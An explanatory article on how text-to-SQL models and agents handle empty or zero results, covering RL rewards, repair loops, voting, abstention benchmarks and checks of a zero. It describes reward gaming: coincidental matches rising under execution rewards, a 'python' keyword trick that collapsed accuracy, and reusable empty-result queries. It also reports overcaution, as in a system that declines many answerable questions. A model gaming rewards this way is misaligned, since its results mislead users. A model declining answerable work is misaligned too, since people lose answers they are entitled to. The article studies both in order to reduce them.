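The researchers then trained a small model of 3.35 billion parameters with the single-database reward and, separately, with the milder altered-database reward. They ran this comparison with three random seeds, which set the order of the questions and other random parts of training. Each run lasted 60 steps, with four questions per step and six queries per question. They counted a test answer as correct only if it matched on the original database and on four more that a separate program had altered.

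| Seed | Single-database reward | Altered-database reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 7.6% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| All three | 11.7% | 8.4% |

The model scored 9.4% before reinforcement learning, so the altered-database reward didn't improve it on questions about the simulated shop. The difference between the two rewards is much less certain, with a 95% interval across seeds that runs from 13.7 points worse to 7.3 points better. On Spider, the altered-database reward was 1.6 points ahead, again with an interval that includes zero. Running only seed 1 would have led to the opposite conclusion from running only seed 2.

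The two rewards rarely differed. In every run, 84 to 88% of the generated queries matched on the original database, and only 5 to 8% of those failed on a copy. In one altered-database run, 28 of the 240 groups contained unequal rewards, and the single-database reward would have produced 26. Both models therefore learned from about a tenth of their training questions.

A second experiment used 36 hard questions on which 89% of the model's earlier matches were coincidental. With the single-database reward, the share of queries that matched on the original database but failed on an altered copy rose from 59% to 73% during training. With the strict altered-database reward, it stayed at 53%. This is direct evidence that an execution reward can make coincidental matches more common. But final accuracy was 7.1% with the single-database reward and 6.3% with the altered-database reward, so preventing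 that rise didn't make the model more accurate. The experiment used only one seed.

### Why removing false rewards might not help

Zhu and Choi found that about a third of rewards went to refuted queries, while Rai and colleagues found 5 to 8% in their main runs. The tests differed because VeriEQL can construct any small database on which two queries give different results, whereas Rai and colleagues had two or three fixed copies. BIRD's questions are also more varied than questions about a simulated shop. So the training experiment can't show what removing false rewards would do where they make up a third of the total.

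A larger experiment on computer code also found little benefit from stricter tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained models to write programs and rewarded them for passing tests. One group was graded on the original tests, about three per task, and the other on about a hundred different tests per task. Nearly half of the false rewards under the original tests went to programs with real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the models with the stricter tests were only 0.2 points ahead on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75 points. The false rewards didn't increase during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs.

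*Rate or Fate?* (2026) offers a partial explanation. It describes a reward by

$$J = \text{share of correct answers rewarded} - \text{share of wrong answers rewarded}.$$

In its model of training, errors in the reward mostly slow learning as long as $J$ is positive, but learning stops when $J$ is zero. An execution reward that rewards every correct query and 29.5% of wrong ones has a $J$ of about 0.7. In the earlier invented example, where the true answer is zero, 70% of wrong queries also return zero, so $J$ is 0.3. If every wrong query returned zero, $J$ would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from these questions.

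This calculation treats false rewards as random, but a query that filters on `positive` earns its reward every time the answer is zero. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the rate of false rewards matters less than whether the model can find a way to trigger them. They describe an arithmetic experiment in which any answer containing the word "python" earned the reward. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When including the word earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't adopt the trick.

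Most coincidental matches don't give the model a trick it can reuse. Averaging items instead of orders, for example, works for one customer and fails for the next. `SELECT 1 WHERE False` is more reusable because it works for every question with an empty reference result. But if such questions make up at most 15% of the training set, as in BIRD before filtering, a model that used it everywhere would earn less than one that answered most questions properly. The risk is greater if the model can tell when the trick will work. An exploratory query that returns nothing is a useful hint that the reference result is empty too, and a model could learn to submit that query without checking whether the filter was right.

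As with benchmarks, developers could keep these questions in training by also running each query on an altered database. `SELECT 0` and the filter on `positive` would then both fail on the copy with an added Leeds patient. This adds little computing time, since running the copies took Rai and colleagues about a millisecond per query. But their experiment had no zero-answer questions, so it doesn't show whether a model trained this way would learn to recognise a true zero.

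## What do AI agents do when a query returns nothing?

When a query returns nothing, an agent can report the zero, rewrite the query and try again, or abstain. It should report a true zero, such as the clinic's count of Leeds patients with malaria. It should rewrite a query that gives a false zero, such as a count of all positive tests that filters on `positive`. If an outside laboratory had kept the malaria records, the database would still return 0, but the agent should abstain.

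### From discarding empty results to repairing them

Developers treated empty results as mistakes before today's language models existed. *Robust Text-to-SQL Generation with Execution-Guided Decoding* (2018) described a method for smaller neural networks that wrote a query piece by piece. The method ran the partial queries and discarded candidates that failed or returned nothing. It required no retraining and raised one model's accuracy on WikiSQL's test questions from 78.4% to 83.8%.

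Discarding empty results makes sense if nearly every question has an answer, but it would also discard the 8% of reference queries in the repaired version of WikiSQL that return nothing.

Many current systems ask the model to try again instead. *THOR* (2025), which answers questions about business databases, has the model write a new query if the result is empty, the query fails or the answer gets a low rating, up to a fixed number of retries. *SDE-SQL* argues against this kind of blind retrying because an error message usually contains enough information to fix the query, but an empty result doesn't, and even people have to run a few test queries to find the problem. Its model therefore looks for a likely cause and tests possible fixes with small queries before changing the original.

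*MCI-SQL* gives the model different instructions for different results. If the query returns an empty list or a count of 0, the instructions list three possible faults: a value in the wrong format, a value that doesn't match the stored one, and a join between columns that hold different kinds of information. In the charter-number example, the repair works like this:

1. The model searches for `CharterNum = '40'`, and the query runs but finds nothing.
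2. The program detects the empty result and adds the instructions to the model's context.
3. The model checks how the column stores its values and finds that it pads them with zeros.
4. The model changes the condition to `CharterNum = '0040'` and runs the query again.

The model can go through up to six rounds of correction. With one query per question, the correction step raised accuracy on BIRD's development set from 69.4% to 71.1%. That gain also includes repairs to queries that failed or returned NULL, so repairing empty results accounts for only part of it.

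### How repair can turn a true zero into a wrong count

The same loop can make a correct query wrong. Suppose the clinic's staff enter `POSTPONED` when a patient misses a test, and three Leeds patients missed malaria tests in 2025. The correct query returns 0, so the model receives the instructions for an empty result, which suggest ignoring capitalization and searching for partial matches with `LIKE`.

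| Condition on the test result | Leeds patients counted |
|---|---|
| `result = 'POS'` (correct) | 0 |
| `LOWER(result) = 'pos'` | 0 |
| `result LIKE '%POS%'` | 3 |
| No condition | 25 |

If the model stops at the first query that returns any results, the manager reads that three Leeds patients tested positive for malaria, when all three had missed their tests.

*MCI-SQL* has a partial safeguard. After searching for partial matches, the model is supposed to choose the one stored value that fits the question and match it exactly. That leads back to `POS` and a count of 0, which triggers the same instructions again. Under those instructions, the model must "adjust your answer to return valid results", with no mention that an empty result could be correct. The instructions for NULL are more careful because they include a warning not to add filters just to remove the NULL.

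Benchmark scores can hide this damage. In the earlier invented test of 10,000 questions, the model returned 570 false zeros and 470 true ones. If repair fixed half of the false zeros, it would gain 285 correct answers, and the score would rise even if repair spoiled 60% of the true zeros. But if half of all questions had a true answer of zero, there would be 300 false zeros and 4,700 true ones. Fixing half of the false zeros would then lower the score if repair also spoiled more than about 3% of the true ones. BIRD's development set has only two empty reference results, so its scores would barely reflect the damage.

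The retry rule that Orzechowski and colleagues tested did not make any correct answers wrong. But agents' final answers came back empty so rarely that the rule applied to only about three correct ones, far too few to estimate how often it would make a correct answer wrong.

The evidence is better for queries that fail to run. *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that repairing such queries added 1.24 to 3.72 percentage points to the BIRD scores of most of the models it tested. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, repair cut the number of final queries that failed to run from 116 to 24 but added only 1.69 points, or about 26 more correct answers. Most of the queries that stopped failing therefore probably returned a wrong result without an error message. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a repair loop on a cancer research database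 eliminated database errors but increased the number of incorrect results.

*MIRA* (2026) explicitly requires that a repair system not turn a correct query into an incorrect one. But it measures correctness by comparing results on one database, so a repair that changed `POS` to `positive` in the Leeds query would count as harmless.

### How voting treats an empty result

Many systems write several queries for each question and choose the most common result. If empty results and counts of 0 are included, unrelated mistakes can make 0 the most common result. Suppose nine queries count the clinic's positive malaria tests in 2025. Three are correct and return 40. Four return 0 for different reasons: one filters on `positive`, one filters on `Malaria`, one reverses a range of years, and one joins a table whose patient numbers never match. The other two return 31 and 36, so the system chooses 0.

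Excluding empty results creates the opposite problem. Luo and colleagues generate up to 32 queries per question and score each one by how often its cells appear in the other results:

$$S(c) = \frac{1}{|T(c)|}\sum_{t \in T(c)} f(t)\,\mathbb{1}[t \text{ is not NULL}].$$

Here $T(c)$ is the set of cells in the result of query $c$, each with its row and column, and $f(t)$ is the number of queries whose results contain cell $t$. An empty result has no cells, so the system scores it 0. The system also chooses its final query only from those that returned rows.

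Suppose the manager asks for the names of the Leeds patients with malaria. Thirty of the system's 32 queries correctly return nothing, while two leave out the condition on the test result and return 25 names. Even if the system's repair step left all the queries unchanged, the system would choose the result of the two wrong ones. If all 32 queries returned nothing and repair didn't help, the system would discard them and generate a new set, using the old ones as examples of failure.

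A count of 0 avoids this because the query returns it as a row. A true zero can therefore win the vote if the query counts the patients, but not if it lists them.

Borchmann and Wydmuch (2025), in *Query and Conquer*, choose the query whose result is most similar to the others. They measure the similarity of two result tables as

$$S(A,B) = \frac{\text{number of matching cells}}{\max(|A|,|B|)},$$

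where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of cells in the two tables. With 30 queries per question, this raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, from 44.1% to 54.8% on BIRD.

For two empty tables the formula gives $0/0$, so the outcome depends on how the programmer handles that case. Suppose eight of ten queries return nothing and two return the same list. The empty result is chosen if two empty tables have a similarity of 1, but the list is chosen if their similarity is 0, because the eight empty results then don't count as matching one another.

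### When does an empty result justify abstaining?

An agent can be right to decline a question by luck, without having checked anything. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, a research database with the hospital records of about 365,000 patients. The questions in each pair differ in one condition, and only one of them has an answer in the records.

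In one pair, the answerable question states that a patient's second hospital stay included a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and asks for the earliest blood potassium result from that stay. The answer is 4.3 mEq/L. The unanswerable question replaces "second" with "first". The patient had no such diagnosis during the first stay, so the correct response is NULL.

Other unanswerable questions are about a record that doesn't exist or has a missing value. The agent gets one question at a time and isn't told which kind it is. It can take up to 20 turns to run SQL or Python code before it answers.

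On an unanswerable question, the agent succeeds only if it returns NULL and its earlier queries produced evidence for that response. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judges the evidence by these rules:

| What the agent has seen | Enough to justify NULL? |
|---|---|
| An empty result from a query with the right scope | Yes |
| A complete list of events that lacks the requested one | Yes |
| An empty result from a query with the wrong scope | No |
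| Only a failed query | No |
| Only a shortened preview of a longer result | No |
| Nothing, because it ran no code | No |

If an agent filtered the clinic's tests on `positive`, its empty result would have the wrong scope, so a NULL based on it would fail. The agent's written explanation can't make up for missing evidence. But a later failed query doesn't cancel evidence the agent has already found.

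The rules also distinguish NULL from 0. If a measurement is zero, the correct answer is 0, not NULL. But an agent can't report a count of zero records as the value of a measurement that nobody took or an average that doesn't exist. If the clinic's manager asks for the highest cost of a positive malaria test among Leeds patients, an answer of 0 would suggest that there was a positive test and that it was free. *EHR-RobustGym* leaves out simple counting and yes/no questions, so it doesn't test whether an agent accepts a true zero, such as the clinic's count of Leeds patients.

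On average, seven models accessed through outside services solved 62.2% of the answerable test questions but only 37.9% of the unanswerable ones. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the results for each type of unanswerable question.

| Model | Answerable questions solved | Unanswerable questions solved | NULL on unanswerable questions | Share of those NULLs with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
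| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 62% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 64% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 60% | 89% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 37% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 81% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 29% | 91% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 46% |

GPT-4.1 returned NULL on 80.6% of the unanswerable questions, more often than any other model in the table, but only 35.3% of those responses had evidence behind them. If the benchmark had counted every NULL as a success, GPT-4.1 would have ranked first instead of fifth. Kimi-K2.5 almost always had evidence when it abstained, but it abstained on little more than a third of the questions that required it.

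Part of the gap between the models' averages on answerable questions (62.2%) and unanswerable ones (37.9%) comes from a privacy rule. For questions about groups of patients, the agent must not report an average or similar figure if fewer than five patients, hospital stays or other units qualify. In 260 of the 1,008 unanswerable questions, one to four qualified, so the data contained a figure that the agent had to withhold. GPT-5.4 solved 21.5% of these questions, compared with 72.1% of the group questions where none qualified. Without those 260 questions, the seven models' average on unanswerable questions would be about 45%, still well below 62.2%.

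Agents sometimes drop a condition from the question, as a repair loop can drop one from a query. In the potassium example, GPT-5.4 noticed that the patient had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation during the first stay, but it reported 4.3 mEq/L from the second stay anyway. Another question asked for the dose in a patient's second insulin entry. Staff had marked that entry as not given, so the agent counted only the doses that staff had given and reported the next one. Both numbers were in the database, and none of the agent's queries had failed. GPT-5.4 failed without any code execution error on 42.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 20.2% of the answerable ones.

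An agent can also succeed on a question once and fail on another attempt. Over four attempts at each question in the full test, GPT-5.4 succeeded at least once on 82.4% of the questions but every time on only 44.5%.

### Teaching a model to abstain

Qiao and colleagues first added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to check for evidence before answering. This raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate on unanswerable questions from 26.3% to 32.3% but slightly lowered GPT-5.4's.

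Training had a much larger effect, which depended on the mix of questions. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in three ways on 1,000 worked examples.

| Training examples | Answerable questions solved | Unanswerable questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Answerable only | 35.4% | 1.1% |
| Unanswerable only | 0.0% | 51.8% |
| Half of each | 30.1% | 29.4% |

When trained only on answerable questions, the model learned to write working queries but learned almost nothing about abstaining. Text-to-SQL training sets that exclude every question with an empty answer could have a similar effect. However, those sets are usually used to train models through rewards rather than worked examples, and an empty answer isn't always a reason to abstain.

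Rewarding a model for success on both answerable and unanswerable questions doesn't guarantee that it improves on both. After training on worked examples, Qwen3-32B solved 48.8% of the answerable questions and 40.3% of the unanswerable ones. Further training with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, raised its score on answerable questions to 62.8% but lowered its score on unanswerable ones to 37.7%. Using PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, produced the same 62.8% on answerable questions and raised the score on unanswerable ones to 58.5%. The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so chance could explain some of this difference.

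### How many answerable questions does an agent decline?

An agent that abstains on everything never gives a false zero, so a study of abstention also has to measure accuracy on answerable questions. Saxer and colleagues wrote 80 unanswerable questions about the cancer database, ten in each of eight categories. They told a model, Llama 3.3 70B, when to respond "unanswerable question" and gave it up to five examples each of answerable and unanswerable questions. The model detected close to 80% of the unanswerable ones. Its accuracy on 99 answerable questions stayed at about 60% when they added the unanswerable examples.

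The model nearly always detected when a question needed a column that didn't exist, but when the column existed and only the value was missing, it detected the problem at most five times out of ten. The model relies on the schema, which lists columns but not their values. These results may overstate its accuracy, because the examples of unanswerable questions came from the same set of 80 as the test questions.

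One of the missing-value questions asks for all genes overexpressed in Martian cancer tissues. The researchers count it as unanswerable, but "none" is also correct under the closed-world assumption. The difference between these answers matters more to a user who makes an ordinary typing error. If someone asks the clinic about "malria", a reply that the database has no such disease is more useful than a count of 0.

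*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) uses fixed rules to make this distinction. Its system, QueryProof, keeps a list of permitted values for certain columns and abstains if a question uses a value that isn't on the list or concerns a period the database doesn't cover. A small, 7-billion-parameter model writes the SQL, but the rules determine whether the system answers. In one version, a further check withholds low-confidence answers or passes the question to a larger model.

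Lee tested the system on 80 questions about two artificial business databases. Forty were answerable, 16 needed data that the databases lacked, and the rest were ambiguous or asked for something forbidden. For comparison, he tested a 32-billion-parameter model with none of the rules.

| Outcome | QueryProof with confidence check | QueryProof without it | Larger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **40 answerable questions** | | | |
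| Correct answer | 24 | 26 | 16 |
| Wrong number | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Declined | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| Unnecessary request for clarification | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Query failed to run | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| **16 questions without the necessary data** | | | |
| Answered anyway | 9 | 9 | 13 |

With the confidence check, QueryProof gave no wrong numbers on the 40 answerable questions, but it declined to answer 12 of them. The check eliminated two wrong answers and two correct ones. It didn't help with the 16 questions that lacked the necessary data, and QueryProof still answered nine of them.

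The test is small and favours QueryProof. Lee wrote the databases, questions and rules himself, and he found that five phrases in the rules could only have come from the test questions. He removed them before running the test, but he had already designed the system knowing some of the test's contents. The questions come from only ten templates, and when Lee accounted for this, the uncertainty range for QueryProof's overall advantage over the larger model included zero.

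QueryProof also checks that a result isn't empty before returning it. Lee ran QueryProof's checks on 140 queries known to be correct, and the checks rejected none, which suggests that none returned an empty result. At the clinic, the same check would reject a correct query for the names of Leeds patients with malaria, because the correct result is empty.

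## How can a zero be checked when no reference query exists?

In ordinary use, nobody has written a correct query in advance. The clinic's manager has only a question, a generated query and a result of 0. Retrying until rows appear can replace a correct zero with a wrong answer, so an agent needs a way to judge the zero before it changes the query. The oldest method comes from the 1970s, when programs answered typed questions with a parser and a dictionary instead of a language model.

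### Correcting the question instead of answering "none"

Kaplan's *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) gives the example of a user who asks a database which students got an F in CIS500 in spring 1977. The system replies "Nil". The user asks whether anyone failed (no) and how many people passed (zero), and only then asks whether the university taught the course that term (no). All the answers are correct, but the early ones are misleading.

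Kaplan explains this with the idea of a *presumption*, a statement that follows from all but one of a question's possible answers. If 12 people passed CIS500, or 30, then the course took place, and only the answer "zero" leaves that open. Someone who knew there had been no course would have no reason to ask, so the question shows that the user believes there was one, and a plain "zero" lets the user go on believing it. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) gives the general rule that a system must add information to prevent a literal answer from leading the user to a false assumption.

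Kaplan's system, CO-OP, finds false presumptions by running parts of the query. If "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" returns nothing, CO-OP checks whether the database has any students, any linguistics courses, any students who got Fs in courses, and so on through all nine connected parts of the query. It then reports the smallest part that came back empty, for example "I don't know of any linguistics courses." CO-OP runs these checks only after an empty result, so they add no work when the original query finds something.

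Sometimes a query returns nothing even though each of its parts returns results. In a session with a database of research projects, a user asked CO-OP what NASA headquarters sponsored in numerical methods. CO-OP found no false presumption in the question, so it answered that there were none and listed the projects that NASA sponsored in other areas.

CO-OP corrects the user's mistakes but doesn't check its own translation of the question. If it had translated the manager's question with `positive` instead of `POS`, it would have replied that there were no positive tests. That is also false, but the error is much easier to recognise than in "no Leeds patients tested positive", because everyone at the clinic knows that some tests come back positive.

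### The smallest part of a query that returns nothing

Godfrey (1994), in *Minimization in Cooperative Response to Failing Database Queries*, studied how to find the part responsible for an empty result. A *minimal failing subquery* is a set of conditions from the query that returns nothing together, but returns rows if any one of them is removed. Fokou, Jean and colleagues (2016), in *Handling Failing RDF Queries*, set out the procedure for finding one:

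1. Drop one condition and run the rest of the query.
2. If the rest still returns nothing, leave that condition out for good.
3. If the rest returns rows, put the condition back and keep it.
4. Repeat with the next condition until each has had a turn.

The procedure relies on the fact that adding a condition can't bring rows back. Write $R(Q)$ for the rows that query $Q$ returns and $Q \setminus t$ for the query without condition $t$. Then

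$$\text{if } R(Q) = \varnothing \text{ and } R(Q \setminus t) \neq \varnothing, \text{ every minimal failing subquery of } Q \text{ contains } t.$$

If some failing set didn't contain $t$, it would be part of $Q \setminus t$, and $Q \setminus t$ would return nothing either.

Here is the procedure on the clinic query that filters on `positive`:

| Condition dropped | Conditions still in the query | Rows | Decision |
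|---|---|---|---|
| `city = 'Leeds'` | disease, result, year | 0 | Leave out |
| `disease = 'malaria'` | result, year | 0 | Leave out |
| `result = 'positive'` | year | Many | Keep |
| `year = 2025` | result | 0 | Leave out |

Only `result = 'positive'` is left. The zero has nothing to do with Leeds, malaria or 2025, since no test in the database has that result. (The program should count matching rows at each step and not reuse the query's own calculation.)

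The correct query gives a different picture. Suppose that dropping each condition in turn returns these rows:

| Condition dropped | Rows returned | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| `city = 'Leeds'` | 40 | Positive malaria tests in 2025, from any city |
| `disease = 'malaria'` | 12 | Positive tests of Leeds patients in 2025, for other diseases |
| `year = 2025` | 3 | Positive malaria tests of Leeds patients in other years |
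| `result = 'POS'` | 25 | Malaria tests of Leeds patients in 2025, with other results |

Every condition is necessary for the zero, so the procedure keeps all four. The zero is credible because each value in the query occurs in the data together with values from the other conditions, which rules out a misspelling that matches nothing. The join also works for at least some Leeds patients. If the patient numbers in the two tables never matched, the query would return nothing whichever of these conditions the program dropped. The rows also let the agent give a more useful answer, that no Leeds patient tested positive in 2025 but there were three positive tests in other years.

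A correct query can also have a short failing subquery. If the manager asks about Ebola and the clinic has never tested for it, the procedure stops at `disease = 'Ebola'`, even though the zero is correct. The agent should then say that the clinic has no Ebola tests on record, as CO-OP would have done.

Finding one minimal failing subquery takes only as many extra queries as there are conditions. But a query can have several minimal failing subqueries, and which one the procedure finds can depend on the order in which it drops the conditions. Fokou and colleagues give the example of a search for the ages of lecturers who teach a database course and study the Semantic Web. In their example data, nobody's age is recorded, and no lecturer has a recorded research interest. Either gap alone empties the result, so someone who fixed only the one the procedure found would still get nothing.

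Godfrey showed that finding a fixed number of these sets stays manageable as queries get longer, but finding about as many sets as there are conditions is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. This matters little for short queries, because four conditions have only 15 possible combinations and a program can run them all.

### A wrong query that passes

Suppose the `tests` table also has a `prelim_result` column for a quick test at reception, while `result` holds the laboratory's finding. The manager wants confirmed cases, but the model filters on `prelim_result = 'POS'`. Suppose also that one of the 25 Leeds tests was negative at reception and positive in the laboratory. The correct answer is now 1, but the model's query returns 0.

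| Condition dropped from the wrong query | Rows returned |
|---|---|
| `city = 'Leeds'` | 33 |
| `disease = 'malaria'` | 10 |
| `year = 2025` | 2 |
| `prelim_result = 'POS'` | 25 |

This false zero looks as credible as the true one. Dropping conditions shows whether they can match anything, but not whether they express the manager's question. A condition that nobody asked for can therefore pass too. If the manager wants to know about all years and the model adds `year = 2025`, the zero depends on that condition, so the procedure keeps it. Here the row counts help more than the verdict, because a manager who sees that the year condition excluded three positive tests will probably notice the mistake.

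The procedure also misses a filter value that is wrong for only some of the rows. If a second branch of the clinic records positive tests as `P`, the filter on `POS` still matches the main branch's tests. Even if the second branch had recorded a positive malaria test for a Leeds patient in 2025, the row counts could be the same as those for the true zero, and the query would pass.

### Stored values and known rows

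Listing a column's values catches that last mistake.

```sql
SELECT result, COUNT(*) FROM tests GROUP BY result;
```

The list would show `NEG`, `POS`, `POSTPONED` and the second branch's `P`, along with the number of tests with no result. It would also show that `positive` doesn't occur. But it wouldn't show that the model chose the wrong column, because `prelim_result` contains `POS` too. It also doesn't show whether the joins are correct, and it is little use for a column with thousands of different names or for codes that only the staff understand.

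A *control query* searches for a record that someone already knows about. The manager may remember that a patient from Bradford tested positive for malaria in 2025. If the agent changes only `Leeds` to `Bradford` in the query, that patient should appear. With the filter on `positive`, the patient does not appear, so the query is wrong.

A control query must include the part of the original query that might be broken. *“Not found” is not “does not exist”* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched a company's chat messages for an event, found nothing and reported that the event had never happened, although it had. The agent had put a person's display name in a field that expected an ID number, and the service returned an empty result instead of an error. The agent had also run a control query, which worked, but that query didn't use the ID field.

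The article also shows a control that works, using four invented messages. A search for "alpha" in one channel on January 3 finds nothing. A search for "beta" with the same channel and date finds a message known to be there, which shows that the channel and date filters can match.

A control query has to change at least one of the original conditions, because a known row that met all of them would already show that the zero is wrong. The control doesn't test any condition it changes. The Bradford patient can't reveal a misspelling of Leeds, so the manager would need another control for that, such as a Leeds patient who tested positive for dengue.

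Controls require some human knowledge, but they can find mistakes that dropping conditions misses. A control patient who tested negative at reception and positive in the laboratory would expose a query that uses the wrong column, though one who tested positive both times wouldn't. Controls can also reveal hidden rows. If a row-level security rule hides one ward's patients, every query from the same account will miss them, but the manager may remember a patient from that ward and notice that the results leave them out.

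### A second query

The agent could also have another model write a query for the same question without seeing the first one. If the new query returns three patients, at least one of the two queries is wrong. If it also returns 0, the agreement is weaker evidence that the zero is correct if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

In the earlier invented test, 1,040 of 10,000 queries returned zero, and 45% of those zeros were true. Suppose two models with the same error rates both return zero. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that the zero is true is

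$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.94^2}{0.05 \times 0.94^2 + 0.95 \times 0.06^2} \approx 93\%.$$

Here 0.94 is the chance that a query returns zero when the true answer is zero, and 0.06 is the chance that it returns zero when the true answer is not. If the second model always repeats the first one's result, the chance that the zero is correct stays at 45%. If it repeats that result half the time and is otherwise independent, the chance is about 60%.

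Models given only column names are likely to share some mistakes. `positive` is a natural guess for anyone who hasn't looked at the data, so two models could easily both make it. The second query is more informative if whoever writes it has different information, such as a list of stored values.

### Rows that are neither true nor false

*Handling SQL Nulls with Two-Valued Logic* (2020) notes that SQL drops rows where a condition is unknown as well as rows where it is false. The result therefore doesn't show why a row was dropped. A query can separate the two cases by counting the rows where $p$ is true, where `NOT p` is true, and where `p IS NULL` is true. Every row belongs to exactly one of these groups.

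Rigger and Su (2020), in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning*, used this split to test database software. If the three groups don't add up to the result without the condition, the software has a bug. In an example from the paper's slides, MySQL returned a row when it listed every pair of rows from two tables, but returned nothing for any of the three groups. Rigger and Su found 175 bugs in widely used systems, 77 of which caused wrong results. So a zero can occasionally come from a bug in the database software.

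For a generated query, the useful number is how many records have an unknown value. For example, if four of the 25 malaria tests of Leeds patients in 2025 have no result yet, that number is four.

| Condition | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| `result = 'POS'` | 0 | 21 | 4 |
| `result = 'positive'` | 0 | 21 | 4 |

With the correct filter, the split improves the answer to "no Leeds patient has tested positive so far, but four results are missing". It also exposes the earlier `NOT IN` mistake, in which one sample without a patient number emptied a list of untested patients. Those patients would all appear in the unknown group. But the split can't detect a misspelt value. `NEG` differs from both `positive` and `POS`, so both filters give the same three numbers. The split also misses rows that an inner join removed before the count.

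### Asking a model to check the query

None of these checks establishes whether the query matches what the user asked. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can judge that without a reference query. As a baseline, they gave a model the question, the schema and the query, and asked whether the query was correct. They compared this with two longer procedures.

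In *round-trip critique*, a model that hasn't seen the question translates the query back into English. Another call to the model then rates how well the translation matches the original question from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 passes. This can reveal a missing condition or a reversed comparison. But a query that filters on `positive` would probably translate back into the manager's exact question and pass.

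In *synthetic execution*, a model invents a tiny database and works out what answer the question should have on that data. The program runs the query on the database and rejects the query if the result differs from the expected answer. According to the paper, a random sample of real rows often contains nothing relevant to the question, so the answer is trivial. Invented data avoids this problem when checking a zero, because it can include a Leeds patient with malaria even though the clinic has none.

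This catches the filter on `positive` if the model writes `POS` in the result column, because the query then returns 0 instead of the expected 1 and fails. If the model makes the same guess as the first model and writes `positive`, the query passes. Alrashed and colleagues included example values in the schema, which should help.

The tests of these checks used Gemini 2.5 Pro on queries from the Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA benchmarks. KaggleDBQA is a smaller set of questions about eight real databases. The wrong queries came from a strong text-to-SQL system, so they were realistic.

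| Check | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question to the model | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| Round-trip critique and synthetic execution must both accept | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |

Simply asking the model missed more than three quarters of the wrong queries. Combining the two longer procedures works because they tend to miss different queries. If their mistakes were independent, they would both accept about 39% of wrong queries, and in the measurements they both accepted 40%.

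The table uses execution accuracy to label queries, so some queries labeled correct are wrong. One BIRD reference query counts the cities in Orange County, Virginia, without `DISTINCT`. It gives the right number only because Orange County has no duplicate rows. For Loudoun County, the same query would return 36 instead of 16. The researchers inspected 90 of the reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found that 63 were wrong or had an ambiguous question. Correcting for this, they estimate that synthetic execution rejects only about 4% of correct queries and accepts about 41% of wrong ones. They describe inspecting only the reference queries, so the 41% estimate seems to assume that the generated queries synthetic execution had accepted in their place were correct.

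The paper does not report results for zeros separately. If the corrected rates applied to the earlier invented test, synthetic execution would accept 383 of the 400 zeros from correct queries and 264 of the 640 from wrong ones. Correct queries would then account for 59% of the accepted zeros, compared with 38% of all zeros, an improvement but not enough to make a zero trustworthy.

A system can abstain when a check rejects its query. Without checks, the text-to-SQL system in the study gave 73 correct and 27 wrong answers per 100 questions. When all three checks had to accept the query, it gave 49 correct and 10 wrong answers and abstained on 41. The checks make the overall result worse if a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, but better if it does twice as much harm. Synthetic execution took 51 seconds per query on average and round-trip critique took 41, compared with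 8 for the direct question, so a developer might run the two slower checks only on empty and zero results.

### Can a model notice a damaged query?

A model may do better when the query itself makes no sense. For *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026) wrote 90 queries about films in Cypher, the graph query language, and introduced errors into 75 of them. Some required a film to date from both before and after 2020. Others reversed a relationship or used an absurd one, such as an actor who `EATS` a movie. Many of these errors would make a query return nothing on ordinary data. The researchers asked five models to explain each query and point out any problems.

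| Model | Damaged queries noticed (of 75) | Correct queries flagged (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner, hosted | 67 (89%) | 0 |
| o1-preview | 66 (88%) | 1 (7%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64 (85%) | 5 (33%) |
| o3-mini | 58 (77%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B, run locally | 51 (68%) | 7 (47%) |

These detection rates are much higher than those of Alrashed and colleagues, but the task was easier. Many of the faults were obvious, and the prompt told the models to look for reversed relationships and badly formed names. All the models flagged the absurd names and the contradictory conditions, though only three queries had contradictory conditions. Most struggled when a query left out the type of a record and gave its variable a misleading name. The false alarm rates are very uncertain because only 15 queries were correct. Even a model that raised no false alarms could have a true rate of up to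 about 20%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

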